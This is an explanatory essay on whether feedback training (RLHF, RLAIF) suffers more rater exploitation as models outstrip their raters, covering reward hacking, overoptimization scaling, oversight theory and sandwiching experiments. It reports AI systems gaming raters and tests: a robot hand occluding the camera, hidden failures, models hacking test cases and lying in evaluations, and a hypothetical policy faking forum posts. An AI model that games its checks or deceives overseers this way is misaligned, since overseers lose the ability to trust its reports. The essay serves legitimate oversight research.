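# Does Feedback Training Fail More as Models Outstrip Their Raters? Predictions, Experiments and Results

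## What is feedback training, and what does it mean to exploit a rater?

In feedback training, an AI model produces answers, a person or another AI system rates them, and the model is adjusted to make the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers of chatbots and other large language models use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, and for tasks that have no answer key. If the rater regularly approves a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more likely too. Researchers disagree about whether this problem grows or shrinks as models become more capable than their raters.

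### From ratings to rewards

Before feedback training begins, the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and has usually also been trained on example answers written by people. Once feedback training starts, the model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The rater is the person or system that scores its answers.

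In the most common setup, the policy writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this is practical because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of their examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent news, and the user prefers the second.

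People are too slow to rate every answer in a long training run, so developers usually fit a reward model to the ratings. This is a second AI model that gives each answer a number, and its developers tune it until the numbers predict the choices people made. The standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then does the rest. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and each update raises the probability of answers that scored well. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

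A small amount of human rating can support a lot of training. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration built with DeepMind, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made the comparisons in less than an hour, while the policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. For nearly all of that practice, the ratings came only from the reward model.

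Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces the human rater with an AI model, called the judge. The judge may pick the better answer in each pair, often using a list of written principles, and the developers then fit a reward model to its choices as before. The judge may also supply the reward directly. In the Google DeepMind experiments reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge voted eight times on each solution to a maths problem, and the reward was the share of votes that approved the solution.

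Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low cost. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and one AI preference at under a cent. Lambert also says that, as a rule of thumb, human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings have less noise but more bias. If that is right, it matters a good deal here, because a policy can learn to exploit a rater's bias.

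### An example with 100 answers

In this hypothetical example, a policy answers the same 100 questions before and after training. A rater has a few minutes to accept or reject each answer. Someone later checks every answer against a gold label, which is a more reliable verdict from an answer key, hidden tests, or an expert with ample time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
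| Correct answers the rater accepts | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers the rater accepts | 12 | 26 |
| Approval | 66% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 65% |

The policy is no better at the task, but a developer who sees only the approval row sees a gain of 14 points. All 14 extra approvals went to wrong answers, which raised the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts) from 12 in 40 to 26 in 40. The policy may now state its mistakes more confidently, or surround them with detail that takes too long to check.

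Exploitation is this learned rise in answers that the rater approves but that are wrong or worse by the gold label. Correctness can rise at the same time. If correct answers had risen to 65 and the rater had accepted 22 of the remaining 35 wrong ones, the policy would have both improved and exploited the rater. Exploitation also does not require any intention to deceive, since training only has to reward whatever happened to win approval.

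Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used measures of this kind with real raters. They computed the false-positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, if the policy learned to answer the easy questions correctly, its remaining wrong answers would be on harder questions, and the rater might accept more of them even if the policy had not learned to exploit the rater.

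### The robot hand

In the best-known real case, which predates chatbots, OpenAI was training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with people judging short video clips. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the raters approved. The developers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which let the raters judge depth.

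The raters had the right idea of grasping but lacked a view from the side. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a general theory of such cases. Their example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the installation worked or the assistant hid a failure. If the user tends to assume it worked, training rewards hiding failures.

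In this theory, the overestimation error is the amount by which a rater's estimate of an episode's value exceeds its true value. For answers that are either right or wrong, an overestimate is a false positive. Lang and colleagues prove that when raters see only part of what happened, a policy that is best by their ratings but not truly best must increase the overestimation error, give up some true value to make its good work more visible, or both. The proof describes the end point of training with unlimited data, so it establishes an incentive but not how far any particular training run will follow it.

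### What exploitation is not

The rater approved twelve of the wrong answers in the table before training started. Those were ordinary capability errors that the rater missed. For example, a policy that cannot do long division will make mistakes, and a hurried rater will sometimes overlook them. Accepted mistakes count as exploitation only if training made them more common, so a single measurement taken after training cannot establish exploitation.

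Random errors in the ratings weaken the training signal, but it still favours correct answers, and no style of wrong answer does better than any other. Suppose a rater accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, purely by chance. A correct answer then earns approval 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, a difference of 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect rater. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, reports that random errors mostly slow learning down, although they can also lower the final accuracy.

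*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic grading errors by training small models on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted graders. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. The paper also tested a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at about 64%, compared with about 86% under an uncorrupted grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1% because the model began writing imitation computer code followed by a made-up result.

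The initial error rate was a poor predictor of collapse, which could begin even when that rate was very low. Collapse depended on whether the policy could find the trigger and repeat it. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a false positive exploitable when it depends on a property of the answer that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

The last case that can be mistaken for exploiting a rater is one where the rater wants something the developer does not. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this separately from raters who are careless, cannot see enough, or can be misled. They cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and give the selection of raters as a possible reason, though the cause is unclear. If raters reward a political slant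 because they share it, the model has not fooled them.

A rough way to tell whether a rater was fooled or simply has different preferences is to show them the gold label. A rater who was fooled will want to withdraw their approval. This test is less clear for flattery, because some people would still prefer an answer after learning that it merely agreed with them. Questions with checkable answers avoid most of this problem, which is one reason so many of the experiments use mathematics and code.

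### How a score can rise while quality falls

The reward used in training is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the developer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each equally worth cleaning. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second does twice as much good. They also prove that, across all possible policies (including those that act partly at random), every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any proxy can therefore rank some policies wrongly, and whether training reaches those policies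 depends partly on how far it moves the model from its starting point.

The usual measure of that travel is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Let the trained policy write many answers. For each one, compare how probable it was under the trained policy with how probable it would have been under the starting model, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average:

KL = average of [log P_trained(answer) − log P_start(answer)].

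A KL of zero means that the two models behave identically. If every answer the trained policy gives is eight times as probable under that policy as under the starting model, the KL is log 8, or about 2.1. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward, which penalizes the policy for giving answers that the starting model would almost never have written. KL is also used to measure optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training has optimized for the proxy.

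Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of that pressure. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a policy against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

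They also tried a simpler method that involves no training of the policy, which is to draw n answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. There the gold score followed

gold gain = d(α − βd), with d = √KL.

The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at the start, and β sets how quickly the damage builds up. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different shape and used far more KL to reach a similar result, so KL figures from different methods are hard to compare.

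The gold score falls, rather than levelling off, only if the proxy's errors get worse in the direction that training moves the policy. Chance errors alone are not enough. An employer who hires the applicant with the top exam score is selecting partly for luck, so the hire will tend to be less able than the score suggests, but higher scorers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues show this for a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise. Under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that the worsening errors arise because hard optimization pushes the policy towards answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

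More ratings help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL allowed. By this result, the safe amount of KL grows only with the logarithm of M, so collecting a thousand times as many comparisons raises it by about 7 units.

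In both of these studies, however, the gold model is also the rater. The studies therefore measure how far a reward model departs from the rater it imitates, but cannot show whether the rater was right. Wen and colleagues distinguish true correctness, the human rating, and the training reward that stands in for the human rating. Extra comparisons from the same raters bring the training reward closer to the human rating, including any errors the raters share.

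### The capability gap

The relative ability of policy and rater matters because of the raters' own mistakes. The capability gap is, informally, how much better the policy is at a task than its rater, and it is negative when the rater is better. It can change during a single training run. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge got about 67% of the held-out maths problems right when asked to solve them itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it, while the judge's ability stayed the same.

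A policy can exploit raters who are more capable than it is; the people watching the robot hand knew far more about grasping than the policy did. But a rater who could not have solved a problem has fewer ways to notice that a solution is wrong, and developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. It therefore matters whether exploitation rises, falls or stays level as models outstrip their raters by more. Wang (2026) notes in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that a wide gap between policy and judge often just means a weak judge, so the judge's own quality might account for the exploitation however strong the policy is.

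## Why do some expect exploitation to grow with the gap, and others expect it to shrink?

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that raters make mistakes and that training can reinforce those mistakes. They disagree about what happens as policies improve, and much of that disagreement is about whether raters will improve too. Pessimists expect a stronger policy to find more of the rater's mistakes. Optimists expect the same progress to provide better help for raters, and they think this help can keep up with the policy.

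### The case that exploitation grows

The pessimists' argument needs three premises: raters' errors follow patterns, a more capable policy is better at finding those patterns, and its work is harder to check. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) presents the argument as a stage dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist whose lines draw heavily on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Simplicia, who is hopeful about current methods. Doomimir says that people who press the thumbs-up button on whatever looks good to them will make mistakes, so training pushes the model towards "playing the training game", which means learning what actually produces the reward rather than adopting the goal its developers intended.

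Simplicia doubts that rater errors do so much harm, and cites a result on handwritten digits. A network can learn to read digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label remains slightly more common than the most common wrong one. If the noise is spread evenly over all ten digits, twenty-one labels for a picture of a 1 will include, on average, three 1s and two of every other digit, so the network learns to answer 1. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't also reduce performance only a little.

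The condition in that result also weakens it as a reply. If people label 1s as 7s more often than they label them correctly, the network learns to output 7, and more labels from the same people only reinforce the error. Errors that most raters share have the same effect. Nearly everyone approves of a widely believed falsehood, and they may also approve of a page of detailed citations that nobody has time to look up. The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues are consistent with this, since random grading errors mostly delayed learning while a repeatable trigger could wreck it. So the pessimists seem right that some errors are systematic, but the digit experiments can't show how common such errors are on the tasks developers care about.

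In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt (2023) argues in detail for a less obvious claim, that a more capable policy finds more of its raters' blind spots. He defines deception as fooling the supervisor rather than doing the task, because fooling earns at least as much reward, whether or not the model intends to deceive. A model with few ratings to learn from has to rely on its pretraining text, which contains plenty about politeness and truth but less about how to mislead a particular person. More ratings teach it where the raters' blind spots are. More pretraining text teaches it more about what a person knows and which sources they are likely to check, and longer conversations let it adapt to one individual. Steinhardt cites evidence that models repeat the views of the person they are talking to, and that this tendency appears as models get larger.

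If he is right, more ratings from the same raters would not be better data, because they would also contain more information about the raters' weaknesses.

Steinhardt also explains why the trouble could arrive late and suddenly. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7. A typical good answer gets 6, a blatant deception gets 6.5 if the rater misses it, and it gets 1 if the rater catches it. With a chance p of getting away with it, deception pays on average when

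6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6,

which means p must exceed about 91%. A policy that could fool the rater 90% of the time would do better to answer honestly, and one that could do it 92% of the time would do better to deceive. In practice the chance varies from question to question, so deception would spread through the easier targets first. The threshold also depends on what honest work earns. If a hard task brings an honest answer only 5 points, deception pays above 73%, so on this arithmetic the tasks at the edge of a policy's ability are the ones where it would start.

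In a continuation of Davis's dialogue, for which the researcher John Wentworth wrote Doomimir's lines, Simplicia answers that feedback training only adjusts a model that has already learned from human writing. Developers penalize KL divergence from the starting model, which keeps the policy close to it, and a model that began bribing or threatening its raters would have moved very far away. Doomimir replies that nobody has shown that a small KL rules out the exploits that matter. Simple arithmetic supports him. If the starting model writes in a confident, citation-heavy style one time in ten, a policy that always writes that way has a KL of only log 10, or about 2.3. If the starting model would offer a bribe once in a million answers, a policy that always offers one has a KL of about 13.8. The penalty therefore does little to prevent ordinary bad habits, though it is a decent guard against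 bizarre behaviour.

Doomimir also reports hearing from people who have worked with RLHF that larger models exploit rater mistakes more and are harder to steer. Simplicia asks for details and gets few. She suspects that the stories describe policies exploiting a flawed reward model, which is a different fault from fooling the people whose ratings the reward model imitates. Doomimir's account is weak evidence because it is secondhand, has no numbers, and does not separate those two faults. But it does put the pessimists' prediction in a testable form.

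The remaining premise is that better work is harder to check. A reviewer who approves any program if they can't find a security hole in it rewards both programs without holes and programs whose holes they can't detect. A model that is better at programming can write more of the second kind. Steinhardt adds that a policy that can act on the world can change what the rater sees. If raters reward answers that agree with them and cite a source, a policy with internet access could open fake accounts on a forum, post the answer the raters agree with, and link to it.

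### The case that exploitation shrinks

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, has made the best-known case for optimism. He first disputes the claim about checking, telling the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluation is easier than generation "for a lot of tasks that we care about". For example, a reader can follow a proof they could never have found, and a programmer can confirm in a minute a bug that someone else spent a day locating.

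Leike (2024), in the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposes using AI assistants to help people supervise models. Checking an answer is easier than writing it, and an assistant that points out flaws makes checking easier still. The assistant's criticisms are short and easier to check than the original answer, so people can supervise the assistant too, perhaps with the help of another one. Each new generation of models then improves both the model being trained and the assistants.

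He does not claim that this will work for every capability gap. He aims for a system that is slightly better than people at alignment research and aligned well enough that people can trust its results. That system would then help align the next one. Under this plan, the gap stays small at each step.

The weak point is that one bug proves a program wrong, but no comparably short piece of evidence proves that it has no bugs. An assistant helps a great deal when it finds a flaw, but may do harm when it finds nothing if the rater takes that as a sign that the work is sound. Whether checking is easier than doing the work also depends on the task. Checking a sum is easy, while checking advice whose effects appear in ten years may be no easier than giving it.

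Leike describes an early OpenAI experiment in which people inserted bugs into a chatbot's programming answers and the team trained a critic model to point out flaws. The critic missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than an ordinary chatbot did, and Leike estimates that the same gain would have taken about thirty times as much pretraining compute. But the test bugs came from the same source as the training bugs. The team then asked people to separate correct programs from faulty ones without running them. In what Leike calls "a resounding 'maybe'", people did better on average with the critic's help, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance.

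In another project, researchers trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. They trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly, another to write wrong solutions that looked right, and a small model to tell the two kinds of solution apart. As this training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions faster and more accurately. When the team trained a model for correctness alone, people became worse at judging its solutions. This gives some support to the pessimists' worry that better work is harder to check, but it also shows that developers can train against the effect. However, the checkable model performed well below the level it could have reached with ordinary training.

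Leike seems to have been troubled most by OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small model stood in for a human rater working without assistance. The researchers trained the small model on half the data with correct labels and had it label the other half, then trained a much larger model on those labels. On a range of language tasks, the larger model did better than the small one, and its advantage grew with its size across four orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. On predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF, performance mostly stayed flat as the larger model's size increased. Leike takes this as "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale".

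The large model did little better than its teacher, but the results don't show it doing worse as it grew. Leike describes models that are "severely under elicited", meaning that poor ratings leave much of their ability unused. This is different from exploitation, and the experiment had no reinforcement learning in which a policy could search for answers the teacher wrongly rated highly. Leike also notes that people are different from small models, and that in 2024 people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

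Optimists also dispute the common use of rambling, unhelpful or inconsistent chatbots as evidence that feedback training works badly. Raters would have disliked most of those answers too. The model produced them because it could not yet predict or deliver what raters wanted, and greater capability fixes that. The optimists are right about this, but a model that gets better at predicting raters' approval also gets better at predicting when they will mistakenly approve of a bad answer. Bad answers can therefore become less common while those that remain become more convincing.

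### How the two sides read current models

By January 2026, Leike had new evidence on both sides. His essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", but also lists failures in the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to hack test cases. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but still regards the problem as open. So people can think present models behave well without being confident about later ones.

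In 2026, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lowered his estimate of how hard the technical problem is at a given level of capability, but raised his estimate of how badly companies would handle it. He agreed that current models will generally admit their mistakes when asked directly, and he thought they mostly make no serious effort to hide them. Given how much these models cheat on their tasks, he would have expected more concealment. He was less sure about very rare concealment, particularly in Claude Mythos Preview, because an earlier version of that model had shown it. He had also expected companies not to release models that cheat so plainly, because the habit looked easy to train away, and he says he was wrong.

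A model that cheats and then admits it when asked has exploited a rater who did not ask. That fault is easy to correct, and it falls short of the skilled deception that Steinhardt's threshold describes. But easy corrections only help if developers make them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites Greenblatt's view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and Leike's point that a solvable problem is not the same as a solved one. On both men's view, whether help for raters keeps pace depends partly on how much effort developers put into it.

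### Two slopes

It helps to write the disagreement down. Let E(m, r) be the amount of exploitation after training on some task at a set optimization pressure. Here m is the policy's capability and r is the rater's effective capability, meaning what the rater can do with whatever help is available. The pessimists' argument is mostly about raising m while r stays where it is. Leike's argument lets r rise as m rises, because the rater's helpers come from the same technology as the policy. The total change is then

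dE/dm = ∂E/∂m + (∂E/∂r) × (dr/dm).

The term ∂E/∂m is the fixed-rater slope, which is how much exploitation changes when only the policy improves. The whole expression, the assisted slope, adds the effect of a better rater, ∂E/∂r, multiplied by how fast the rater improves as the policy does. If exploitation falls as the rater improves, ∂E/∂r is negative, and the two slopes can have opposite signs.

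Suppose, for illustration, that exploitation rises by 4 percentage points for each additional unit of policy capability and falls by 5 for each additional unit of rater capability.

| Gain in rater capability per unit gain in the policy | Change in the gap | Change in exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no added help) | +1.0 | +4.0 points |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 points |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.5 points |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −2.0 points |

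A pessimist who studies the top row and an optimist who studies the bottom row would both report their results correctly. In the row for 0.9, exploitation falls even though the gap widens. That can happen only because, in this example, the rater's capability affects exploitation more than the policy's does. If the gap alone mattered, the two effects would be equal in size, and exploitation would fall only when the gap narrowed.

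Part of the disagreement remains after this clarification. Simplicia questions whether exploitation grows steeply with the gap when the rater is fixed, citing Gao and colleagues' finding that the policy's size made little difference to how far it overoptimized a reward model. Pessimists doubt that assistance reliably raises r. The assistant is also a model, and if developers train it on ratings of how helpful its criticism seems, it may learn to write criticism that seems helpful whether or not it is.

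### Three formal models

The theory by Lang and colleagues, in which raters see only part of what happened, supports the pessimists on direction but has little to say about either slope. Training maximizes apparent value, the rater's estimate of an episode, which can differ from true value in either direction:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Take three possible policies for some job, again with invented numbers:

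| Policy | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well out of sight | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Stops to show its work | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Hides its failures | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The ratings put these policies in exactly the wrong order. Lang and colleagues call the bottom policy's behavior deceptive inflation, because it raises both the overestimation and the apparent value compared with the truly best policy. The middle policy shows overjustification, their term for giving up true value to make good work more visible. Their example is a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in. The parents see a lot of vacuuming, but the house gets no cleaner as a result, and they have to listen to the noise.

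The theory assumes unlimited comparisons from a single rater who has settled preferences and is competent to judge whatever they can see. It does not include a capability gap. Policy capability matters only indirectly, since a weak policy might not discover how to hide its failures. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect more exploitation as policies improve, but does not predict how much.

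It also suggests another way the two sides could seem to disagree when they are measuring different things. For answers that are either right or wrong, overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the rater accepted 26 of the 40 wrong ones after training, a false-positive rate of 65%. Suppose that a stronger policy gets only 20 wrong and the rater accepts 16 of those. An optimist would point to the fall in accepted errors from 26 to 16 per hundred answers, while a pessimist would point to the rise in the false-positive rate to 80%.

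The gap does appear explicitly in the work of Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it, and rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_model − S_overseer)/400)),

where each S is a player's score at that particular game. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Skill at the game depends in turn on general ability, for which they use scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. They assume that skill is flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and then goes flat again once the player has nothing left to learn.

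On the straight part of the line, a constant gap becomes more dangerous as both sides advance if general ability raises the model's skill more steeply than the overseer's, and safer if it raises the overseer's more steeply. With slopes of 4 for the model and 5 for the overseer, the overseer keeps up with the model if its general ability improves 0.8 times as fast, which is also the break-even rate in the invented example above.

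In the Debate game run by Engels and colleagues, two models argued opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge that could not see the source material picked the winner. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. Two other question sets showed a similar pattern, and on another, performance mostly stayed flat for both judges and debaters. Taken at face value, these results show a fixed-rater slope of about zero and a clear benefit from improving the judge, which is close to what an optimist would hope for. But the researchers also estimate that when the overseer starts 400 points behind in general ability, oversight by debate succeeds only 51.7% of the time, even if it works through intermediate models in the best number of steps, compared with 50% for a judge that picks at random.

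Two features of the experiment limit what this result shows. Debate sets equally able models against each other, so some of the flatness for debaters comes from the format. The researchers also told the models to argue for their assigned side instead of training them against the judge, so no model could learn what this judge tends to get wrong.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow from the economics of employment, where workers neglect the parts of a job that the boss does not measure. An answer has many qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The AI model divides limited effort among all of them, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by what it has learned of the developer's real aims. They prove that it will put too little effort into the qualities that are not evaluated and that the result will be worse than it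 could have been.

For example, suppose that readability and accuracy matter equally, that quality grows with the square root of effort, and that the evaluation covers only readability. A model guided half by the evaluation and half by the true aims puts 80% of its effort into readability and 20% into accuracy, which makes overall quality about 5% lower than the best split, 50 to 50. If total effort doubles, the split stays at 80 to 20 and both qualities improve. So the theorem gives a reason to expect distortion at any level of capability, but does not by itself imply that the distortion grows.

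The prediction that exploitation grows with capability rests on a further assumption, that the coverage of evaluation stays the same or shrinks as models become more capable. Wang and Huang argue that this is so because capable models produce longer and more intricate work, but they acknowledge that they have not derived it. Building on it, they conjecture that beyond some level of capability a model will spend effort making its output harder to evaluate, and that further gains could then leave the developer worse off. They call that range a capability trap and analyze it only partially. This part of the model restates the pessimists' premise about checking in symbols. An optimist can accept the theorem and reject the assumption, since Leike proposes that evaluation should improve with capability.

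They do prove a related result about growth in the number of tools a model can use. Each new tool may interact with every existing one. If every pair matters, ten tools require 55 checks, counting each tool on its own as well as each pair, and a hundred require 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91% of what needs checking with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. Coverage shrinks towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This is a real worry about AI agents, but it depends on how many tools they have rather than how intelligent they are, and AI assistance might make that many checks affordable.

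### What would count against each side

The pessimists' claim about a fixed rater would be weaker if someone trained a series of increasingly capable policies against the same unaided rater, at equal optimization pressure, and the false-positive rate stayed level or fell. Steinhardt's threshold complicates this test, because a pessimist could explain any level rate by saying that the policies were not yet good enough at deception. Researchers could rule that out by locating the threshold beforehand. They could measure the reward a given rater gives to honest answers, undetected deception and detected deception, and work out how often deception must succeed to earn as much as honesty. They could then instruct each policy to fool that rater and record its success rate. If policies passed the threshold and training still did not teach them to deceive, the pessimists would struggle to explain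 the result.

Optimists would have to weaken their claim if exploitation kept rising even when developers trained the policy against raters assisted by models as capable as the policy. Exploitation of unaided raters does not count against their prediction, because they expect raters to have help. An assistant's success at finding planted bugs does not support their view until developers have trained a policy against that assistant.

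In 2021, Yudkowsky considered tests in which people who are easy to fool rate a model and people who are harder to fool check the outcome. He thought such tests could be informative, but he wanted anyone who reported a success to list the circumstances it might depend on, such as a model too weak to understand human psychology in detail, training that applied only a little optimization pressure, or test questions that resembled the training questions. A trend that favoured the optimists under those circumstances might not continue beyond them, and a policy that fooled the checkers as well as the raters would not show up in the measurements.

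## What would a dose-response experiment vary and measure?

A dose-response experiment sets a suspected cause at several levels and measures the effect at each, as a drug trial does when different groups of patients take different doses. Here the suspected cause is the capability gap between the policy and its raters, and the effect is exploitation. The policy has to be better at the task than its raters, but someone still has to know which of its answers are wrong. Researchers usually solve this by using raters who are worse than the policy and checkers who are better.

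### Sandwiching

Yudkowsky's remarks about easily fooled raters were comments on a draft of Cotra's "sandwiching" proposal. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested that researchers choose a task at which some people are less capable than the model and others are more capable, then look for ways to help the less capable group match the other group's judgments. Her example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had learned a lot about illness but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. A layperson training such a model could not easily tell whether it was giving the best advice it could, but a doctor could.

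In the projects she sketched, experts would first train a model to write short programs, answer long questions about economics or physics, or translate between English and French. Then people who could not program, knew little about the subject or spoke only one of the languages would try to train a model to the same standard. They could have help, such as a model that explains technical terms or a way to divide the problem among many people.

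Under published criteria, a sandwiching project should have a trustworthy measure of success, a model that can outperform its raters, a task on which ordinary feedback training falls well short of what the model could do, and a plan for improving on that training. Ideally, a larger model would do no better under the same training, because that would suggest that supervision is limiting performance.

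Researchers can get raters who are worse than the model by recruiting people without the relevant knowledge or by handicapping capable people, for example by showing them only short snippets of a document that the model sees in full. Handicaps are easier to adjust. But a rushed expert may well make different mistakes from a novice who has plenty of time, so a dose-response experiment should vary expertise and time separately.

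Sandwiching with people is also slow, since an experiment can take weeks to set up and each question may take tens of minutes. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker language model plays the non-expert, which cuts the wait to hours and makes it easier to add levels, but can't reveal mistakes that only people make. A conceptual problem is that if the stronger model differs from the weaker one only in ability and always does its best, the weaker model should accept whatever it proposes. Feedback training largely removes this problem because it rewards the stronger model for approval, whether or not its answer is right.

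In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) report the first test and describe a full sandwiching programme with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust the model without expert help until they are satisfied, and then experts review the result. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and start again. They aim for a method that eventually works on the first attempt, without an expert to check it.

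In their own, simpler experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an Anthropic assistant, and answer keys replaced the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, which is drawn largely from practice exams in specialized subjects. The rest came from QuALITY and were about stories of some 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
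|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat both the model and people alone, though they fell short of the expert estimates. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for outscoring the model without help. This kept the remaining participants weaker than the model, as the sandwiching design requires, but made it harder to detect cases where the assistant didn't help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which people supervising a superhuman model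 would not.

The results on confidence are less encouraging. On MMLU, participants' average confidence rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same protocol to people without software expertise who want a model to write a requirements document. It judges a method by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision. That is a good test of a method, but a dose-response experiment needs raters at several skill levels and more than one model. It also needs to train the models on the raters' verdicts. Bowman and colleagues did not do this, so their assistant could not learn what participants would wrongly accept.

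### The fuller design

The design below adds the missing pieces. The levels are illustrative, and each factor has a version for people and one for AI judges.

| Factor | With human raters | With AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Novice, student, professional | Small, medium, large model |
| Time per item | 1, 5 or 15 minutes | Short, medium or long reasoning |
| Assistance | None, or an AI critic | None, or an AI critic |
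| Policy strength | Weaker or stronger model | Weaker or stronger model |

A factorial design tests every combination of levels, here 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cells. Changing one factor at a time would need far fewer cells, but it would miss cases where one factor alters the effect of another. For example, extra time may do little for a novice who doesn't know what to look for, and a critic might help that novice but distract a professional.

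The form of assistance needs as much care as the amount. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of an AI fact-checking assistant, which could supply search results and quotations from websites. The assistant was less accurate on the test claims than the people it was helping, so there was a real chance that it would make their ratings less accurate. The study measured how accurately people rated a fixed set of claims, which is a sensible way to choose an assistant before training a policy against it.

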